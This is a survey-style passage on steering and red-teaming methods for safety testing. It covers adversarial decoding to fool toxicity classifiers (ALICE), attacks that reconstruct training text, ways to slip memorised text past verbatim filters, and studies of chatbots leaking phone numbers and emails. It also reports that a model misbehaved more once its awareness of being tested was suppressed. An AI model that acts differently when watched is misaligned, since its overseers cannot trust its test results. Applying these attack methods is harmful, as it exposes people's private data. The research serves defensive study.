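Researchers have also used steering to write test cases for classifiers. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (Madaan, Bedathur and Saha, 2022) adapts PPLM to do this. Its method, CASPer, changes one attribute of an existing text, for example by adding a place name to a film review. The place shouldn't affect whether the review is positive, so if adding it changes a sentiment classifier's output, the classifier has probably made an error.

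PPLM can't easily rewrite a text because it is designed to continue one. Madaan and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-2 with BART, a model trained to reconstruct its input. Their method, CASPer, uses an attribute model's gradient to shift BART's hidden state before each word, with a KL penalty to keep the result close to the original. It takes about 100 gradient steps, compared with 10 or fewer per token for PPLM.

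CASPer's texts had the lowest perplexity of the six methods tested. Their similarity to the original text scored 0.20 for Yelp reviews and 0.23 for film reviews, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for PPLM. The other four methods all scored higher than CASPer on similarity, so Madaan and colleagues' claim that CASPer preserves content effectively is only partly convincing.

Madaan and colleagues also added the reviews with place names to a sentiment classifier's training data. The classifier's accuracy rose from 89.9% to 92.0% on Yelp and from 90.1% to 91.2% on film reviews. They did not use CASPer to look for toxic text.

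Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used steering to find the mistakes of toxicity classifiers. They wanted statements about minority groups that a classifier would misjudge, including prejudice expressed without slurs or swear words. Their decoding method, ALICE, gives each candidate the score

0.5 · log p_LM + 0.5 · log p_CLF

where p_LM is GPT-3's probability for the next word and p_CLF is the classifier's probability for the label that the researchers want it to give. With equal weights, this ranks the candidates exactly as multiplying the two probabilities would. Hartvigsen and colleagues noted the similarity to GeDi, but in ALICE the prompt and the classifier pull in opposite directions. To find toxic text that the classifier misses, they gave GPT-3 examples of prejudiced statements and steered toward the label "harmless". To find false alarms, they gave it harmless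 examples and steered toward "toxic".

In a test with 125 prompts, the classifier HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of the statements generated with ALICE, compared with 16.8% of those generated by ordinary sampling. The difference is 12 statements and could be due to chance.

When the prompts were toxic, steering toward the "harmless" label had the side effect of making some statements less toxic. People judged 67.7% of the statements generated without ALICE to be toxic, but only 40.3% of those generated with it. Average toxicity fell from 3.75 to 2.97 out of 5. Human ratings were needed to tell whether steering had made a statement less toxic or had only made it look harmless to the classifier.

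The full ToxiGen dataset contains 274,186 statements about 13 groups, half of them labelled toxic. ALICE produced only about 5% of the statements, and GPT-3 wrote the rest from example statements without a classifier. Most labels come from the prompts rather than from people, so some statements labelled toxic are probably harmless.

The data nevertheless improved existing classifiers. Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned HateBERT on equal numbers of statements written with and without ALICE. On three sets of human-written text, the chance that HateBERT scored a toxic text above a harmless one rose from 60% to 71%, from 60% to 67% and from 47% to 66%. Fine-tuning on both kinds of statements worked better than on either alone.

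The red-teaming paper *FLIRT* (2023) later used a toxicity classifier from this project to score replies from GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its methods, which feed earlier results back into the prompt, drew significantly more toxic replies than the few-shot method of Perez and colleagues.

### GeDi, PPLM and activation steering in safety testing

Red teams appear to have rarely used GeDi or PPLM directly. Perez et al. and Wichers et al. cite neither method. The closest uses are CASPer and the classifier from Yu and Sagae, which both borrow from PPLM, and ALICE, which resembles GeDi.

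Prompting a language model to write questions is simpler than training a model to guide generation. It also works with any target that accepts text, while GeDi and PPLM need more access to the model.

Recent safety testing uses activation steering more directly. A model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, which makes the results misleading. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal representations linked to this recognition, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. Like PPLM, this method changes the model's internal state, but the aim is to make the model treat the test as real use, not to push it toward harm.

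Such results still need controls, because steering with vectors unrelated to safety can also weaken a model's refusals. A tester can check for this by steering with other vectors of the same size and comparing the effects. Changes to a model's internal state can also undo much of its safety training, so developers who release a model's weights need to consider what it might write without that training.

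## Testing for leaked personal data

A tester can also steer questions toward personal data. A chatbot can fail such a test in three ways:

- It repeats memorised training text. The text may be private, such as an email, or public, such as a poem.
- It gives out a real person's contact details. These may come from the training data, but also from a web search or from a user.
- It invents details that happen to belong to someone. The model has memorised nothing about that person, who may still get the phone calls.

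The first two overlap when a model repeats a phone number from its training data, but either can happen without the other. Sataua (2026) reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Meta's AI agent Muse shared a seller's home address and arranged a pickup without his knowledge. An agent can get an address from a user's messages or accounts, and searching the model's training data wouldn't reveal that kind of leak.

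### Two tests on one chatbot

Perez and colleagues first looked for copied text in Dialogue-Prompted Gopher's replies to the 500,000 zero-shot questions from their offensiveness test. They had not steered these questions toward private data. A program flagged 1,709 replies, or about one in 300, that shared 13 consecutive words with a training document.

For 821 of these replies, the 13-word sequence appeared only once in the training data, so even text that isn't repeated can leak. The chatbot put the copied words in quotation marks in 393 replies, and 106 replies answered a request for a quote. Some of the copied text was harmless, such as lines by Emily Dickinson. In another case, the chatbot presented a blogger's favourite books as its own favourites.

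Perez and colleagues ran a second test for contact details because a 13-word rule can't detect something as short as a phone number. They changed the prompt so that Gopher wrote 100,000 questions asking for someone's phone number, and did the same for email addresses, home addresses and US Social Security numbers. A program searched the replies for strings with the right format, and the researchers checked which of these were in the training data.

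| Type of data | Replies containing it | Different values | Values in the training data | Values that occur there once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 | 72 |
| Email addresses | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 | 130 |
| Social Security numbers | 1,006 | 825 | 32 | – |
| Home addresses | 1 | 1 | – | – |

Chance can't explain the 479 phone numbers. There are roughly 6 billion possible US phone numbers, so if the training data contained 10 million of them, random guessing would produce only about five matches among 2,790 numbers.

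About 200 of the 479 phone numbers belonged to helplines, government agencies, customer-service departments and similar services. The chatbot sometimes gave these in the right context, especially if they occurred more than 1,000 times in the training data. When a number occurred fewer than 100 times, the context was almost always wrong. In one reply, the chatbot offered a hospital's number as its own. The number was public, but anyone who called it to reach the chatbot would have taken up the hospital's time. The 72 numbers that occurred only once in the training data included real mobile numbers.

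A match with the training data doesn't always mean that private data has leaked. Of the 32 Social Security numbers, 31 appeared to be fake (123-45-6789, for example), and the email addresses included obvious examples such as john.smith@gmail.com. The check also doesn't measure harm from invented details. The chatbot produced 2,311 phone numbers that weren't in the training data. If one in ten possible numbers were in use, about 230 of these would reach someone.

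### Two numbers that a guide can't tell apart

A toxicity guide can often score a text by its wording, but a private phone number looks like a public one. In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has written "You can call 415-555-01" and has two likely endings. One completes a clinic's published number, and the other the number of someone who once posted it on a forum.

| | 415-555-0142 | 415-555-0187 |
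|---|---|---|
| Owner | A clinic | A private person |
| Base model's probability | 60% | 40% |
| Guide: chance that the text is harmless | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability after steering | 60% | 40% |
| Occurrences in the training data | 2,400 | 1 |
| Listed in a public directory | Yes | No |

The guide gives both endings the same score, so steering has no effect at any strength. A guide could learn to suppress all phone numbers, but that would suppress helplines too. The surrounding words can also be misleading, as when the chatbot introduced the hospital's number with "call me at", which suggests a private number.

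Only the last two rows of the table distinguish the numbers, and both depend on information from outside the text. A leak test can get this information in several ways.

Comparing replies with the training data shows whether the model could have copied a number and how often that number appeared in the data. Outside testers usually can't do this, because most companies keep their training data secret. Membership inference methods use a model's behaviour to estimate whether a text was in its training data, but they are a poor substitute. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these methods on texts containing email addresses. The methods scored between 0.5 and 0.6, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

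Developers can also test for memorisation by planting invented strings, called canaries, in the training data and recording them. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) traces this test to research from 2019. If a developer plants a phone number with a random four-digit ending, a model that hasn't memorised it has a one in 10,000 chance of ranking that ending first among all 10,000 possibilities. Canaries measure how readily a model memorises, but they don't show whether it has leaked anyone's real data.

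A directory lookup can show who owns a phone number, even if the model invented it. But many private numbers are unlisted, so a number with no entry may still belong to someone. A person or another program also has to check that the number fits the reply.

Commercial chatbots still give out wrong numbers. Gizmodo (2026), drawing on an article by Eileen Guo in *MIT Technology Review*, described a software developer in Israel who got customer-service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a similar case in Spain, where an engineer received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months because Gemini and ChatGPT had given his number to customers of pharmacies and other businesses. The calls alone don't show whether the chatbots memorised these numbers, found them online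 or invented them.

### Real leaks and good guesses

Counting strings that look like personal data greatly exaggerates leakage. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested seven older open models whose training data included the Enron emails. These are about half a million messages from an American energy company, which a US regulator published during an investigation. One model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, produced an average of 1,632 different email addresses in 5,000 replies, but only 27 were in the Enron part of its training data. For phone numbers, the figures were 939 and 15. The verified counts are minimums because they leave out real details from other sources.

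Larger models leaked more personal data. Makhlouf and colleagues prompted four Pythia models, which differ only in size, with the layout of an email but no real text. The number of verified addresses leaked rose from 6 for the model with 160 million parameters to 263 for the one with 1.4 billion.

Addresses repeated many times in the training data were also more likely to leak. Across all their tests, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. Removing duplicates before training should therefore prevent many leaks, though not all. About half of the copied passages in replies from Gopher, a model more than 40 times the size of the largest in this study, came from text that appeared only once.

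Even a correct address may be a guess. Luo and colleagues measured how much of the answer a prompt gives away:

c = (length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer) / (length of the answer)

If a prompt contains the fax number 555-0186 and the answer is the phone number 555-0187, the two share six consecutive digits out of seven, so *c* is 0.86. For email addresses, a person's name often reveals most of the answer.

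Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. They gave each model the text that came before an email address or phone number in its training data. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses correctly. The average *c* was 0.90 for these addresses and 0.50 for the ones it got wrong. Among prompts with a *c* below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. When they gave the models only personal details such as a name, about 80% of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, most of which closely matched the name.

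Luo and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had substantially overestimated the privacy risk. But Makhlouf and colleagues count a correct guess as a leak because it still exposes someone's address. Whether a model guessed or memorized an address matters most when choosing a remedy, since deleting the address from the training data won't stop a model from guessing it.

Much larger models do memorise addresses that are hard to guess. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, chose 200 Enron addresses after removing any that followed common patterns, such as first name and surname. They asked three open-weight models for each address several times, in different wordings. They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning on 1,052 factual questions that contained no personal data, and repeated the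 test. They also asked the models to list any Enron addresses they could.

| Model | Addresses recalled before training | After training | Real addresses listed before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | 15.5% | 37.0% | 50 | 83 |

The extra training more than doubled DeepSeek-V3.1's recall, even though that training included no email addresses. As a control, Zhang and Mireshghallah asked the models for the addresses of 100 invented people, and the models never produced any. Both before and after training, about 82% of the addresses DeepSeek-V3.1 listed were genuine, so it had not simply started making up more of them.

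The size of the increase is less certain. Zhang and Mireshghallah reported each model's results from the point in training where it performed best, which may overstate the effect. The invented addresses contained arbitrary digits, so they were probably harder to guess than some of the real ones, which might include nicknames. The Enron emails are famous and widely copied, so a number posted once on a forum may be much harder to extract. The results don't cover the filters that companies add to commercial chatbots.

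The training had little effect on the models' general knowledge or their tendency to refuse. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.78% of the requests for addresses both before and after training. A developer who tested only knowledge and refusals would miss the change, so privacy tests need repeating after every round of training, even when the training material is harmless.

### Reconstructing a classifier's training text

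An attacker can also use PPLM-style updates to try to recover private text. In *Text Revealer*, Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar (2022) tried to reconstruct a classifier's training texts. Such an attack could expose customers' messages if a company trains a classifier on them and then releases the classifier.

Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the classifier and knows what kind of text it was trained on. The attacker uses the classifier to guide GPT-2, since a classifier tends to be most confident about texts similar to its training data. They tested this on BERT and the smaller TinyBERT, using Yelp reviews and short texts about emotions. They treated a random fifth of each collection as the private data and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rest.

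The table shows the share of words in the private texts that the attack recovered, leaving out very common words.

| Classifier and data | GPT-2 without steering | GPT-2 with steering |
|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, emotions | 61.2% | 67.4% |
| BERT, emotions | 59.4% | 67.8% |
| TinyBERT, Yelp | 74.5% | 83.2% |
| BERT, Yelp | 73.2% | 84.3% |

Most of the words counted in these success rates reveal nothing about the private texts. Unsteered GPT-2 recovered 59% to 75% of the words without the classifier, because the public and private texts had similar vocabularies. Steering added only 6 to 11 percentage points, and even that gain may not all come from memorised text, since any classifier for the same labels would steer GPT-2 toward relevant words. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their results with those from a classifier trained only on the public texts.

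The reconstructed sentences were also only approximate. The closest match for a private sentence about feeling "blessed amazed and yes very excited" was one about feeling blessed and grateful for an amazing new life, which captures the mood but not what the person wrote. The study therefore shows that an attacker can adapt PPLM for this purpose, but it is weak evidence that the method recovers anyone's private information.

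### Blocking copied text during decoding

A program can also prevent copying while the model writes. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) tested a method called MemFree. Before adding a token, the program checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, the program sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses another. This resembles GeDi's weighted decoding, except that a lookup replaces the guide and each candidate's weight is either 0 or 1.

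The lookup uses a Bloom filter, a compact record that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags one it doesn't contain. For an 800-gigabyte training set, the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes because it stored only repeated sequences. Including the others would have required 40.5 gigabytes.

MemFree made the output much less similar to the training text, but it still let near-copies through. After a blocked token, the model could change one word, misspell it or write "&" for "and", and then return to the memorised passage. Changing every tenth token is enough to pass the filter, so the model could still copy 45 tokens of a 50-token passage. Without a filter, Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many near-copies as exact ones, though they warned that their automatic measure could miscount.

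They found the same weakness in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Small changes to the style of a prompt, such as different variable names, got memorised code past the filter. Even without these changes, Copilot sometimes produced memorised code with different capital letters or spacing, which the filter missed. The researchers sent their findings to GitHub and OpenAI before publishing them.

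Contact details are even harder to protect this way. In their main tests, Ippolito and colleagues blocked only sequences that occurred at least ten times, so the filter wouldn't block a private phone number that appeared once. Even if the filter stored every sequence, a phone number can be shorter than ten tokens, so there might be no ten-token match if the model put it in a new sentence. Blocking shorter sequences would catch more numbers but also many ordinary phrases.

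A search for exact matches can miss paraphrased data. "Her number ends in eight seven" reveals part of the second number in the example without using digits. Similarly, *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* cites research in which the amount of text a model copied word for word didn't necessarily predict what people could learn by questioning it.

Perez and colleagues suggested more targeted measures for their chatbot. It could give a canned response to requests for quotes, generate a new reply if the first contained copied text without a source, and withhold phone numbers that were rare in the training data. The last measure would have distinguished the clinic's number from the private one in the example, but it requires access to the training data and doesn't stop invented numbers.

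Steering against memorised text would need a signal that distinguishes it from other text. The base model's confidence isn't a reliable one. Models often give memorised text a high probability, but Luo and colleagues found that confidence in an email address or phone number rose with how much the prompt revealed about it, and followed almost the same pattern for details the model had never seen. A guide based on confidence would therefore also suppress predictable text that the model hadn't memorised, including correct answers to ordinary questions.

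Like other decoding-time safeguards, these measures don't change the model, so the personal data stays in it. Developers can reduce the risk earlier by removing names and contact details from the training data, or by using differentially private training, which limits how much the model can learn from any one example. But removing personal details doesn't always eliminate leaks, and Ippolito and colleagues noted in 2022 that differentially private training produced worse language models.
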